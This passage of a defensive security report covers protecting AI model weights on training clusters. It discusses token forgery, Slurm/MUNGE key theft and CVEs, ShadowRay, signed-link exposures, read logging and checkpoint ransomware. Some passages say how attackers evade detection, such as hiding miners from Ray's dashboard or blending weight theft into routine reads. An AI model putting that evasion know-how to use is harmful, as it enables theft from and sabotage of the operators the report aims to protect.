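| Service account token used in Kubernetes | Kubernetes audit log | Kubernetes audit log | Yes, if the log is on and detailed enough |
| Service account token exchanged for cloud credentials | Kubernetes audit log | Cloud log | Often only by account name and time |
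| Token signed with the cloud provider's key | Provider's internal log, if any | Customer's access log, if it has one | No |

Recent versions of Kubernetes put a unique identifier in each service account token and can log it both at issue and at use, which lets a defender match the two records exactly. But cloud logs may record only the service account's name when a job exchanges its token. A long training run makes such exchanges often, so a forger's exchanges under the same name would be hard to tell from the job's own. The defender would have to look for other signs, such as an exchange from an unfamiliar address or one made when no job was running.

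In the Storm-0558 case, the State Department had logs of the forged tokens being used because it had paid for mailbox logging. Only Microsoft could have known that its identity system had never issued the tokens. The department found the intrusion by noticing unusual mailbox access, a method that would have worked equally well against stolen tokens. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later reproduced how the attackers downloaded mail and concluded that they could not have avoided creating the mailbox log entries. When an attacker used actor tokens only to read data, the customer had no record of the tokens being issued or used.

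Even when a team has records of both the tokens issued and the tokens used, gaps in the logs cause false alarms. If a cluster has 10,000 pods and each gets a new token every hour, the issuer creates 240,000 tokens a day. If the logging system loses one issue record in a thousand and the pods use all their tokens, 240 genuine tokens will look forged every day. Teams can reduce the work by starting with the few accounts that can read checkpoints. They should also send the issuer's log to a separate system, since an intruder who controls the login server could add false records to a log kept on it.

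Some providers insert secret data into their tokens so they can detect a forger who doesn't know to include it. The Board recommends this as an extra check but warns that attackers may notice the data and copy it. An easier check, available to anyone who runs an issuer, is an alert on any token signed with a retired key.

### Hardware, key replacement and device binding

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that holds a key and signs with it without releasing it. The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid requires some form of hardware protection for signing keys in US government systems rated moderate or above, and an HSM for those rated high. Hardware protection would stop an intruder from exporting the key and forging tokens on their own machines for years. An intruder who controls the login server could still use the HSM to sign tokens, but they would have to stay connected, and the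 HSM can log each signature, which gives defenders a better chance of detecting the intrusion. Recent Kubernetes versions can pass signing to an outside program, so a self-run cluster can also keep its issuer key in an HSM.

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one works. The draft suggests a maximum of 30 days for a key that a cloud provider uses for several customers, three months for a key that serves one customer, and a year for a key in a company's own system. If Storm-0558 took its key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, any of these limits would have made it useless by May 2023. The limits offer much less protection against an attacker who uses the key immediately, since copying a model's weights can take less than an hour.

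When a token is bound to a device, the user's machine must also prove that it holds its own secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This is less effective against a forger, who writes the whole token and can bind it to their own machine. To stop a forger, the service has to check the device against a separate register that the forger can't edit. One emerging standard, device-bound session credentials, protects browser sessions, so it suits administrators using a cloud console better than unattended training jobs.

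For jobs, restricting the checkpoint role to the cluster's own network is probably more useful, since a forger would then need a foothold in the cluster as well as the key. A developer should also check that its own services reject tokens from the wrong issuer, since accepting them was the mistake that exposed government mail to Storm-0558. An engineer can test this by presenting a valid token from a test cluster to each production service and confirming that the service refuses it.

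Replacing a stolen issuer key is more disruptive than a routine replacement, in which the cluster accepts both the old and new keys while running jobs switch over. After a theft, the cluster has to reject the old key immediately, and jobs may be unable to save checkpoints until their nodes fetch new tokens. Operators who have practised this on a test cluster will know how long the interruption lasts and will be less tempted to leave a stolen key in use until the training run ends.

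## Slurm and the shared cluster: attacks the catalogue does not list

On most Slurm clusters, every machine holds a copy of the same secret key and can use it to certify any user's identity. An intruder who reads the key on one machine can therefore pose as any user on all of them. In Kubernetes, by contrast, only the issuer can sign service account tokens. ATT&CK has no entry that fits the abuse of such a shared key. It also lacks useful entries for several other attacks that are possible because supercomputer users share machines, storage and a job queue.

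### How the parts of Slurm trust one another

Besides its controller, Slurm has a database daemon, or background program, that stores the accounts, including who is an administrator. Another daemon on each GPU node starts the jobs. This node daemon runs as root because it has to start processes under any user's name, so it will start a program as any researcher if the order appears genuine.

Most clusters rely on a separate service called MUNGE to make these messages trustworthy:

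1. A researcher submits a job on the login node, and Slurm's client program asks the local MUNGE service for a credential.
2. The service learns from the Linux kernel which user is asking. It puts the user's number, the time and the machine's address into a short message and seals it with the shared key.
3. The controller hands the credential to its own MUNGE service, which uses the same key to check the seal.
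4. The controller accepts the job as that user's.

The daemons authenticate to one another in the same way. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* tells administrators to put the key on the controller, the database machine, every node and every machine users submit jobs from. Debian's copy of Slurm's quick-start guide adds that user and group numbers must match across the cluster, because a credential identifies a user only by number.

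The same key makes and checks credentials, so any machine that can check one can also forge one. Ordinary users can't read the key file, but root can, which is one way that root on a single node can amount to root everywhere, as NIST warns. After Slurm accepts a user's job, the job runs with "all of the inherent trust of that user", according to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*.

An ordinary user may be able to get the MUNGE key without root access. *Cray EX Security Experiences* (Matthews, 2024) describes tests on Derecho, a supercomputer with about 2,000 nodes at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its nodes start from a system image fetched from a management server. The server accepted any client's claim to be root without checking it, and users' programs could still reach the server after the nodes had started. On a system whose image contains the MUNGE key,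 a user could copy the image and extract the key. Matthews recommends adding secrets only after a node has started, as the center does, and blocking users' programs from the management network.

Matthews also found that the vendor's program for launching parallel jobs let users run code as another user. HPE, the vendor, supplied a working fix ten days after the report, but more than three months later it still hadn't released it to other customers. Matthews is a systems engineer who doesn't specialize in security and wanted something to present at a conference, which suggests that a determined attacker would find more.

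### The 2026 flaw in MUNGE

On 10 February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw that let any user logged in to a machine steal the subkey that protects credentials from forgery. Dunlap (2026), in *CVE-2026-25506*, explains that a malformed message could overflow a buffer in the service's memory and make it leak the subkey. The flaw was in every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO found it during an audit, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that had used it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25506* (2026) confirms that an attacker with the stolen subkey could impersonate any user, including root, and includes a CISA assessment that rates the technical impact as "total".

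Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told Slurm sites in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat a flaw in MUNGE as a "local-root exploit", a way for anyone with an account to become root. The flaw affects Slurm because Slurm accepts any user identity that MUNGE confirms. Other software may do so too, and Samuel (2026), in *Munge (used by Slurm and others) CVE*, lists some versions of the scheduler PBS, the monitoring system LDMS and the container tool Shifter.

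The fix was easy to install. Administrators at several universities reported on the Slurm mailing list that they had updated MUNGE on running clusters without disturbing any jobs. They disagreed only about which machines to update first, and the order turned out not to matter.

Changing the key was much harder. Machines with the old key and machines with the new one reject each other's credentials. OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, warned that sites would have to stop MUNGE across the whole cluster, which affects any running job that needs to authenticate. OSG and Dunlap still advised changing the key, in a planned maintenance window. Wickberg advised against changing it at sites that installed the fix promptly, because Slurm has no safe way to change the MUNGE key while the cluster is running. One administrator planned to wait for the next regular maintenance, which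 would be disruptive anyway.

Wickberg's advice makes sense if the main danger is a user who learns of the flaw from the announcement. But an attacker could have found the flaw earlier, and a stolen key keeps working after the update. A university might reasonably accept that small risk. An AI developer with valuable weights should change the key, preferably just after the training job has saved a checkpoint, so that the outage causes a delay but little lost work.

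### Slurm's built-in authentication

Since version 23.11, Slurm has been able to make and check credentials without MUNGE. The February flaw did not affect clusters that had switched to this built-in system. The Slurm package from Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, uses it, according to Ubuntu's *Cryptography and authentication*.

The built-in system still needs one secret key on the controller, the database machine and every node, so an intruder with root on one node can read this key as easily as MUNGE's.

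Its advantage is easier recovery. Since version 24.05, administrators can store several keys in one file, each with its own name and an optional expiry date. They can add a new key, tell Slurm to reload its settings and retire the old key later, without restarting the whole cluster at once. This makes regular key replacement practical, although after a theft they would have to retire the old key immediately.

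Switching from MUNGE requires stopping Slurm's daemons, and Wickberg warns that switching isn't safe while jobs are running. A site that has to stop the cluster to change its MUNGE key could switch during the same outage. It should check whether other software still accepts the old MUNGE key, because the switch changes only Slurm.

Slurm can also accept JSON Web Tokens from client programs. A web portal that only submits jobs can use such a token instead of the shared key, so there is one fewer copy of the key to steal.

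### Flaws in Slurm itself

A MUNGE credential identifies the sender of a message but not its contents. Slurm therefore ties each credential to its message with a hash, to stop an attacker who captures a credential from attaching it to a different message. In December 2023, SchedMD fixed six flaws, two of which defeated this protection. Ryan Hall of Meta's Red Team X, a group that attacks software to improve it, had reported five of the six. SchedMD said in the release announcement that sites had to update and restart because there was no workaround.

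In *Slurm version 24.05.4 is now available (CVE-2024-48936)*, Wickberg announced a flaw in a new component that manages the steps of a job. Wickberg announced another flaw, in the accounting system, in 2025, and a larger set of fixes in September 2026. The table lists the December 2023 flaws and a selection of the later ones.

| Flaw | Part of Slurm | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-49935 | Node daemon | Reuse a root credential with another message |
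| CVE-2023-49933 | Messages between daemons | Change a message without failing the hash check |
| CVE-2023-49938 | File broadcast | Open files using a false list of groups |
| CVE-2023-49936 | Network protocol | Cause a denial of service |
| CVE-2023-49937 | Network protocol | Cause a denial of service, or perhaps run code |
| CVE-2023-49934 | Accounting database | Insert database commands |
| CVE-2024-48936 | Step manager, where enabled | Run processes inside other users' jobs |
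| CVE-2025-43904 | Accounting system | As a coordinator, promote a user to administrator |
| CVE-2026-65107 | File broadcast | Write files using a false list of groups |
| CVE-2026-65140 | Accounting database | As an operator, alter administrators' accounts |

Slurm's file broadcast feature, which copies a file to all of a job's nodes, has had two nearly identical vulnerabilities. Both let a user change the list of groups that determines which files they may access. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes the later one as a way to write to a path the user couldn't normally reach. On a training cluster, such a path might hold another team's code or checkpoints.

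Fixes can take a long time to reach a cluster. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* delivered several of the 2023 fixes to Ubuntu 22.04 users in May 2026, almost two and a half years late. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) reports that Google updated the default images of its cluster service against CVE-2026-65107 on 27 August, before the public announcement, but will not update images with an older NVIDIA driver. A team that stays on the older driver to avoid disturbing a training run will therefore still have the flaw. The announcements mention no attacks using any of these flaws.

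### The 2020 supercomputer break-ins

The best-known intruders on shared clusters got in with stolen logins. In May 2020, the University of Edinburgh took its ARCHER supercomputer offline after an attack on the login nodes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the university had to replace every password and SSH key. SSH is the usual program for logging in to a remote Linux machine, and an SSH key is a file that can be used instead of a password.

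Other centres soon shut down too. SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020) counted at least a dozen targets in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reported nearly a dozen and named only Germany, Britain and Switzerland.

Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes the security team at EGI, a federation of research computing centres, which reported that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The article also quotes an analysis by Cado Security, which found that the stolen credentials belonged to university accounts in Canada, China and Poland. Cado thought one group had used a known Linux kernel flaw before installing software to mine the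 cryptocurrency Monero.

Intruders can move easily between research computing centres because scientists often have accounts at several and leave the private key for one in their home directory at another. An intruder who becomes root on a login node can collect all the keys left there.

Universities weren't organised to handle a fast-moving attack on several sites. Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* describes the response at the University of Bath, where the manager of the university's own cluster was on paternity leave but still forwarded the first warning about ARCHER at 23:23 on 11 May.

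ATT&CK covers this attack well, with entries such as Valid Accounts, SSH, Private Keys, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation and Compute Hijacking. The public record lacks detail about what the intruders could reach. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* noted at the time that none of the affected organisations had published any. Reuther and Prout (2024) point out in *HPC Security* that even if miners aren't after the data, the operator still has to work out which data they could access.

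### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source system for spreading AI work over many machines. It runs programs that users send to its job interface. By default, the interface didn't check who sent a program, because Ray's maintainers designed it for closed networks and expect operators to provide the security around it. Attackers who found the interface on the open internet could therefore run any code.

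This became CVE-2023-48022. The maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability, so there is no particular version to upgrade to. They have a point, since a job interface has to run users' code. But a setting that is safe only behind a firewall is a poor default, and many operators ignored the warning to keep it on a closed network.

Oligo Security disclosed the first known campaign, ShadowRay, in March 2024. Attackers had been using exposed Ray servers since late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo found it in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

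The second group used Ray much as a researcher would. Its code got a list of working nodes from Ray, then scheduled a job on each one. When a job failed, the attackers read the error messages on Ray's dashboard and corrected their code. They mined cryptocurrency and also searched for Amazon credentials. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a language model wrote some of the code, based on its structure and leftover comments.

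To avoid being noticed, the attackers also limited their miners to about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave processes names that looked like parts of Linux. On one cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use, because Ray didn't count GPU work it hadn't scheduled. Operators should measure GPU use on the node itself and compare it with what the scheduler reports.

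Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The total includes some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Even so, the number of operators making this mistake has clearly grown. Operators should first block access from the internet. An intruder in a notebook on the same cluster may still reach the interface, so operators should also allow connections only from the systems that submit jobs.

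### A test for what is missing from ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK lists ShadowRay as campaign C0045, but a listing does not guarantee that defenders can detect a malicious job among thousands of legitimate ones. A practical test is to call an attack absent unless an entry in version 20 is specific enough for a defender to tell which event to record and what would distinguish the attack from normal work.

Version 20 added techniques focused on AI. They are unlikely to change the results below, because all six behaviours come from shared computing and would exist on a cluster that had never been used to train a model.

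| Behaviour | Nearest entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running code by submitting a batch job | Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) | Absent |
| Altering scripts that run before and after jobs | Event Triggered Execution (T1546) | Absent |
| Impersonating users with the shared key | Forge Web Credentials (T1606) | Absent |
| Planting code in a shared home directory | Taint Shared Content (T1080) | Listed |
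| Posing as other users to the file system | Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) | Absent |
| Reading data left by an earlier job | Data from Local System (T1005) | Listed for files, absent for GPU memory |

**Job submission.** Someone with a stolen account can run code on hundreds of nodes by submitting a job, which is a normal use of the account. A rule based on Scheduled Task/Job detects new timers on a machine or new scheduled jobs in Kubernetes, but a Slurm job creates neither. Defenders can instead check Slurm's accounting database for a dormant account that suddenly requests many GPUs, or a job submitted from an unfamiliar machine.

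Slurm administrators can have each node run a script as root before a job starts and another after it ends, for example to check the hardware and clean up. An attacker who can alter either script gets root on every node where a job runs. According to SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, the controller can now also distribute the scripts that run before and after each task. These run as the job's user, but one altered file could still affect a large part of the cluster. ATT&CK's entries for event-triggered execution name other triggers, such as opening a shell, but not the start or end of a job. Defenders can easily cover this gap with an alert on any change to the scripts, since legitimate changes are rare.

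An attacker who steals a cluster's shared MUNGE key can forge credentials. ATT&CK covers stealing the key through a software flaw, as Exploitation for Credential Access. Its Forge Web Credentials technique covers cookies and login tokens for web services, so a detection written for those won't cover forged MUNGE credentials. The forgery is harder to detect than the theft because every machine makes its own credentials, and no central issuer has a list to compare them with. A defender can check whether the supposed owner of a job had a session on the machine that submitted it, but scripts that submit jobs automatically will cause false alarms.

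**Shared home directories.** The catalogue already covers attacks through shared home directories. Taint Shared Content describes planting malicious files on shared storage, and Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) covers the login scripts an attacker would most likely change. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers changed such a script to keep their access to victims' machines. On a cluster, an attacker can make the change from any node, so monitoring only the login nodes isn't enough.

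**Trust in a node's root account.** When root on one node poses as another user, the storage server receives what looks like a normal request from the file's owner. An alert on access to network drives would go off constantly, since every training job reads from shared storage. *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters* (Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik, 2018), whose model dates from 2005, suggests checking activity against the scheduler instead. A security tool that queries the scheduler can identify nodes that should be idle and flag network traffic that would otherwise seem legitimate. The same check works for storage, where a node reading a user's files while that user has no job there is worth investigating. It won't catch an attacker who waits for the victim's next job on the node.

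**Leftover data.** A program can read what the last job left in GPU memory without opening a file, and the operating system can't distinguish this from any other computation. The only dependable control is to clear the memory between jobs. Files on a node's own disk, by contrast, fit Data from Local System, and a defender can record who opens them.

### The argument that nothing is missing

One objection is that ATT&CK already covers all these attacks as procedures under its existing techniques. A Slurm job is one way to run a scheduled task, and a forged MUNGE credential is one kind of forged credential. MITRE keeps its techniques general on purpose. If it added one for every scheduler and file system, the catalogue would become too long to use, and comparing intrusions would be much harder.

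This argument is right when the goal is to describe intruders. An analyst who wants to know whether two groups behave alike gains little from a separate entry for Slurm. ATT&CK can record ShadowRay without a technique named after Ray, and operators can add their own procedures under MITRE's techniques.

Classifying Slurm jobs under Scheduled Task/Job is misleading when measuring defences, because a team that detects new timers on Linux can mark the technique as covered without having any rule for Slurm. MITRE has already given scheduled jobs in Kubernetes their own sub-technique, Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007), although it could have treated them as a procedure. A sub-technique for batch schedulers would follow the same logic.

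Broad techniques also make it easy to produce a mapping that looks thorough but is no help in detecting attacks. Eventus Security's mapping of ShadowRay 2.0 includes a technique for stealing passwords from LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, but Oligo's account describes attacks on Linux machines, which don't have that process.

MITRE would still need evidence before adding the missing entries. No known attack has used the MUNGE flaw, and the victims in 2020 published little. *Systematic Threat Modelling of High-Performance Computing Systems*, by Elia, Granata and Rak, instead compiles threats from research papers. It draws on the nine papers, out of 106 found, that met its criteria, and defines 23 types of asset, including the job scheduler and the distributed file system. The list is useful for identifying what to protect, but the paper describes possible threats at a high level,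 so a defender would still have to write the detections.

### Keeping users apart

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tries to make each user feel that they have the supercomputer to themselves. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, argue that training every user to write secure code is hopeless, because nearly all of them write software and few are software developers by profession. The laboratory therefore builds the separation into the system:

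| Where users could meet | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Processes | Hides other users' programs and command lines |
| Scheduler | Hides other users' jobs and usage |
| GPU nodes | Gives each node to one user at a time, and allows SSH logins only to users with a job there |
| Files | Stops users from sharing except through approved project groups |
| Network | Allows a connection only if the same user, or an approved group, is at both ends |
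| GPUs | Hides unassigned GPUs and clears their memory after each job |
| Containers | Makes users build images on their own computers, so they never need administrator rights on the cluster |

Some of these measures protect against flaws nobody has found yet. When Slurm's developers announced in 2020 that command lines could leak information, the laboratory had already hidden them. Assigning whole nodes would leave few GPUs idle on a training cluster, since large training jobs normally use every GPU in a server.

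The file rules took more work. In ordinary Linux, the owner of a file can open it to everyone, perhaps by mistake. The laboratory changed the kernel to prevent this and made root the owner of each home directory so that users can't change its top-level permissions. A data steward, usually the project's leader, decides who joins a project group. Prout and colleagues concede that some users find this bureaucratic.

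They also name three remaining leaks. Users can still see the names of files in shared temporary directories. Programs on one machine can communicate through Linux abstract sockets, which don't use files and so aren't subject to file permissions. The network check misses programs that set up their connections directly over InfiniBand.

A larger limitation is that the measures rely on the node's operating system being uncompromised. The receiving machine checks a connection by querying the sending machine for the user who started it, so an intruder with root on the sending machine can falsify the reply. The file rules have the same weakness if the storage servers rely on the node to identify users. User separation makes it harder for someone with an ordinary account to reach other people's work, but it doesn't contain someone who has taken over a node or stolen the shared key.

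Ordinary security products don't fill that gap well. Reuther and Prout explain that these products treat each machine as a separate system and use enough computing power to slow a parallel job. Supercomputer centres therefore get waivers from the rules that require the products, and vendors see no market for a version suited to clusters.

User separation also doesn't protect files from other members of the same project, who are supposed to share them. An AI developer that puts all its researchers in one group would get little protection from the file rules, because an attacker with one stolen account could read every checkpoint the group can. The developer should create a separate group for each model whose weights it wants to protect, and remove people when they stop working on that model.

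## Checkpoint storage: shared links and missing read logs

Project groups control who can open a checkpoint in the cluster's file system, but not who can open the copy in an object store. Object stores let users share files through signed links, which are web addresses that end in a cryptographic signature. Anyone with the link can read the files, or change them if the link allows it, without an account. This is called delegated access, because the person who makes the link passes on part of their own access. Microsoft's version is the shared access signature (SAS), Amazon's is the presigned URL and Google's is the signed URL.

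Researchers use signed links to publish datasets or send a model to a partner. The links are also popular because the file travels directly between the store and the user, so developers don't have to build a server that can relay large downloads (Amazon Web Services, *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs*, 2025).

### How a signed link works

Whoever creates a link chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. Some links also work only from certain network addresses. Software combines these terms with a secret key to compute the link's signature. When someone uses the link, the store checks the signature against the terms. If the holder has changed the expiry date, the check fails and the store refuses the request.

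The signer's own computer can usually do this calculation without contacting the cloud. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, therefore has no record of issuing the most popular kind of link, and an administrator can't find out how many exist. Amazon has the same difficulty. AWS says nobody can restrict the creation of presigned URLs, because the method is public, so controls have to apply when someone uses one.

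| Link | Who can issue it | Longest life | How to cancel it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure account SAS | Anyone with the storage account's key, or permission to fetch it | No limit | Change the key |
| Azure service SAS | The same | No limit | Change the key, or edit the stored policy if the link uses one |
| Azure user delegation SAS | An Entra identity with permission to request a temporary signing key | 7 days | Revoke the temporary key or remove the identity's role |
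| Amazon presigned URL | Anyone with valid AWS credentials | 7 days, or less if the credentials expire sooner | Revoke the credentials or the signer's permissions |
| Google signed URL | Usually whoever can sign as a service account | 7 days, or 12 hours when Google's tool uses a system-managed key | Change the key |

An account key gives full access to an Azure storage account. A team may have signed hundreds of links with one key, and changing the key cancels all of them. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* warns that changing the key also breaks every application that uses it. This gives the team a reason to delay the change after a leak.

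A stored access policy avoids this problem for service SAS links. The link refers to a policy on the server, so an administrator can cancel the link by deleting the policy. Microsoft allows at most five policies per storage container, so a team with a hundred partners can't give each its own. According to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, the other two kinds of SAS can't use these policies.

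The user delegation SAS is the safest of the three because it depends on a person's or program's identity. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that the holder gets only the permissions that both the link and its signer have. Removing the signer's role therefore disables the link, though the change may take some time to take effect. One temporary key can sign any number of links, so Azure doesn't record each one. A service that issues links can put an identifier in each and log it, so that an investigator can match a download to the person who requested the link.

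An Amazon link signed with temporary credentials stops working when those credentials expire. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* lists six hours as the typical lifetime of a cloud machine's credentials. A training job's own credentials usually expire sooner, so an intruder in the job gains little time by signing links. An intruder with a permanent key, however, can sign links that last a week.

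### The Microsoft AI research exposure

Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models through a GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer, which gave readers an Azure link for downloading them. The link used an account SAS that covered the whole storage account, so anyone with the link could also access 38 TB of private data.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for exposed storage. The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The account would have looked private to an administrator checking its settings, because a SAS link doesn't change them.

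The link also gave full control, so anyone who found it could have deleted or replaced files. The models were in a format that can run code when a user loads them, so an attacker could have added malicious code to a model that users downloaded through Microsoft's own repository. For a developer who publishes models, this kind of tampering may be worse than the loss of the private files.

The researchers first put the link on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The link expired on schedule, but nothing stopped someone from replacing it the next day with one valid until October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later, so the storage had been exposed for almost three years.

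Microsoft (2023) said the exposure involved no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported that anyone except Wiz had used the link to reach the private files, but neither published access records that would rule it out.

Microsoft regularly rescans its public repositories for leaked secrets, and the scanner had already found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed the cause of that error. It also widened the detection it supplies to GitHub. That detection had looked for links to sensitive files such as private keys, and it now includes any SAS that lasts too long or grants excessive permissions.

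### Similar exposures

Trend Micro found overly permissive SAS tokens for the storage from which Microsoft distributed PC Manager, a Windows utility. That case involved software releases rather than models, but the risk was similar because an attacker with write access might have replaced a trusted program.

A closer example for AI came in November 2025, when Wiz reported that 65% of the leading private AI companies it examined had leaked secrets on GitHub. One leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about a thousand private models. Like a signed link, the token worked for anyone who had it.

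No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a signed link that exposed model weights on the scale of the Microsoft case. Such a leak could still have gone unreported, because researchers who scan for leaks find only links in public places, and an owner who doesn't log reads may never learn that a stranger downloaded a model.

### Which reads the clouds record

The three large cloud providers log administrative events, such as creating a bucket or changing its permissions, by default. They don't log reads of individual objects, which they class as data events along with writes, unless the customer turns that logging on.

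| Provider | How to record reads | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Data events in CloudTrail, or server access logs for a bucket | Who used a presigned URL, as opposed to who signed it; access logs may also arrive late or incomplete |
| Google | Data Access audit logs, or usage logs for a bucket | Audit logs omit reads of public objects, and the user and address for some browser downloads |
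| Microsoft | A diagnostic setting for each storage account | SAS links that nobody has used |

On Amazon, granting a stranger access to a checkpoint bucket leaves a record, but the stranger's download is recorded only if the customer has turned on one of two logs. Both logs mark requests that used a presigned URL, according to AWS. They also record the identity that signed the link and the address the request came from. If the traffic passed through a shared gateway, that address is the gateway's, and an investigator needs other network records to find the machine behind it.

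Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* says that customers can't switch off the administrative log but must explicitly enable the log of reads. Viewing the read log requires a more powerful role than viewing the administrative log, and a responder should have that role before an incident. Customers can add details such as a job name to a signed link, and these appear in the log when someone uses the link.

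Google's older usage logs fill some of the gaps. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends them for tracking reads of public objects and recording how many bytes each request returned. Usage logs come out hourly, while audit logs arrive within seconds, so usage logs are better for investigations than for alerts.

On Azure, the activity log records administrative actions, including requests to fetch a storage account's key. But legitimate tools fetch the key often, and the log doesn't show what anyone then signed with it. Azure also keeps free usage totals for 93 days, and Wiz suggests searching these for requests that used a SAS. The totals can show that an account receives such requests but not which checkpoint someone read.

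### What it costs to record reads

A program that reads 2 TB of weights in 64 MB pieces makes 31,250 requests. Amazon's list price for CloudTrail data events is $0.10 per 100,000, so recording the whole download costs about three cents.

A real training run creates many more events. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model for 60 days and copies a 14 TB checkpoint to the object store every hour. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, so eight restarts a day is a reasonable assumption. Suppose also that ten evaluation jobs load the weights each day, and that all these jobs transfer data in 64 MB pieces.

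| Activity | Events in 60 days | CloudTrail charge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing hourly checkpoints | 315,000,000 | $315 |
| Reading checkpoints after restarts | 105,000,000 | $105 |
| Reading weights for evaluation | 18,750,000 | $19 |
| Total | 438,750,000 | $439 |

Renting 16,000 GPUs for the same period at $2 an hour each would cost $46 million. Recording only the reads would reduce the logging charge to $124.

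Google and Microsoft charge by the volume of logs. If each entry takes 1.5 kilobytes, this run produces about 660 GB. That costs roughly $300 at Google's list price of $0.50 per gigabyte, and roughly $1,500 at the list price of around $2.30 per gigabyte for Microsoft's standard log analysis service. Storing the logs and feeding them into a separate security product cost extra, and the security product may well be the largest expense.

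Some designs make logging much more expensive. If 100 groups of GPUs each read their own copy of the checkpoint after a restart, recording those reads on Amazon costs $10,500 instead of $105. When a job reads a dataset of a billion small images, recording the reads costs $1,000 each time. The charges can be high for busy accounts, as Wiz says, but checkpoints are large files that relatively few programs read, and a developer can limit the logging to them. Google's read log covers every bucket in a project, so it helps to keep checkpoints in a separate project there.

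### A theft among routine restarts

In this example, restarts and evaluations make about 2.06 million read requests a day. A thief who copies the weights adds 31,250 requests, or 1.5%. That is less than the normal day-to-day variation, so an alarm on the daily total would miss the copy. The copy is also exactly the same size as an evaluation job's download.

The number of requests is also easy to manipulate, because whoever downloads the files chooses how much to fetch in each request. A thief could request each file whole and make a few hundred requests, or spread the download over two weeks and make fewer than two a minute. The number of bytes each identity reads is a better measure, and both CloudTrail and Google's usage logs record it.

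As on a shared file system, the most useful check is to compare checkpoint reads with the scheduler's records. If someone reads a full set of weights and no job accounts for it, a person should investigate immediately. This check won't catch an intruder inside a real evaluation job, but they may still be detected if they read the weights twice or read a checkpoint the job wasn't supposed to test.

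Presigned URLs are easier to detect because training jobs normally authenticate in a different part of the request, and AWS notes that the roles such programs use rarely need presigned URLs. On a bucket that only jobs use, any read through a presigned URL deserves an alert. Staff downloads through Amazon's web console will also trigger the alert, because the console uses presigned URLs too.

### Destruction and extortion

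An attacker who can write to checkpoint storage can hold a training run to ransom. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon described a campaign by a group it called Codefinger, which encrypted customers' data in S3, Amazon's object store, and demanded payment. The group used stolen or publicly leaked AWS keys and didn't need a flaw in S3.

S3 can encrypt an object with a key that the customer sends with the request, and Amazon discards the key after using it. The Codefinger group re-encrypted its victims' objects with its own key, so neither the victims nor Amazon could decrypt them. CloudTrail keeps only a fingerprint of such a key, which isn't enough to recover it. The group also set the files to be deleted within seven days to pressure the victims.

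A training job's cloud role usually has the permissions needed for the encryption, because the job has to read and write checkpoints. The job doesn't need to change the bucket's deletion rules, so an administrator should withhold that permission. Administrators can also block encryption with customer-supplied keys. Amazon announced in late 2025 that it would turn off this type of encryption by default for new buckets from April 2026, but administrators still need to check older buckets that already contain data encrypted this way.

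The default logs would show only one step of such an attack, the change to the deletion rule, because they don't record data events such as rewriting an object. Google Cloud's audit log records a change to the rule but not the deletions that result from it.

While a training job is running, its weights and optimizer state are also in the GPUs' memory. If an attacker destroys the stored checkpoints, the operator should not stop anything until the job has saved a new one to storage the attacker can't reach. Stopping the job first could destroy the last good copy. Once training has ended, the GPUs no longer hold a backup copy, so the final weights need the strongest protection.

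Even when an older checkpoint survives, the developer has to repeat the training done since it was saved. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating one hour of training on 16,000 GPUs costs $32,000. An extortionist could demand a large sum without knowing how to use the model.

### The ATT&CK entries

ATT&CK covers most attacks on stored checkpoints, but many of the matching detections need logs that are off by default.

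| What the attacker does | Closest ATT&CK entry | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the checkpoints in a bucket | Cloud Storage Object Discovery (T1619) | Data events |
| Downloads a checkpoint | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Data events |
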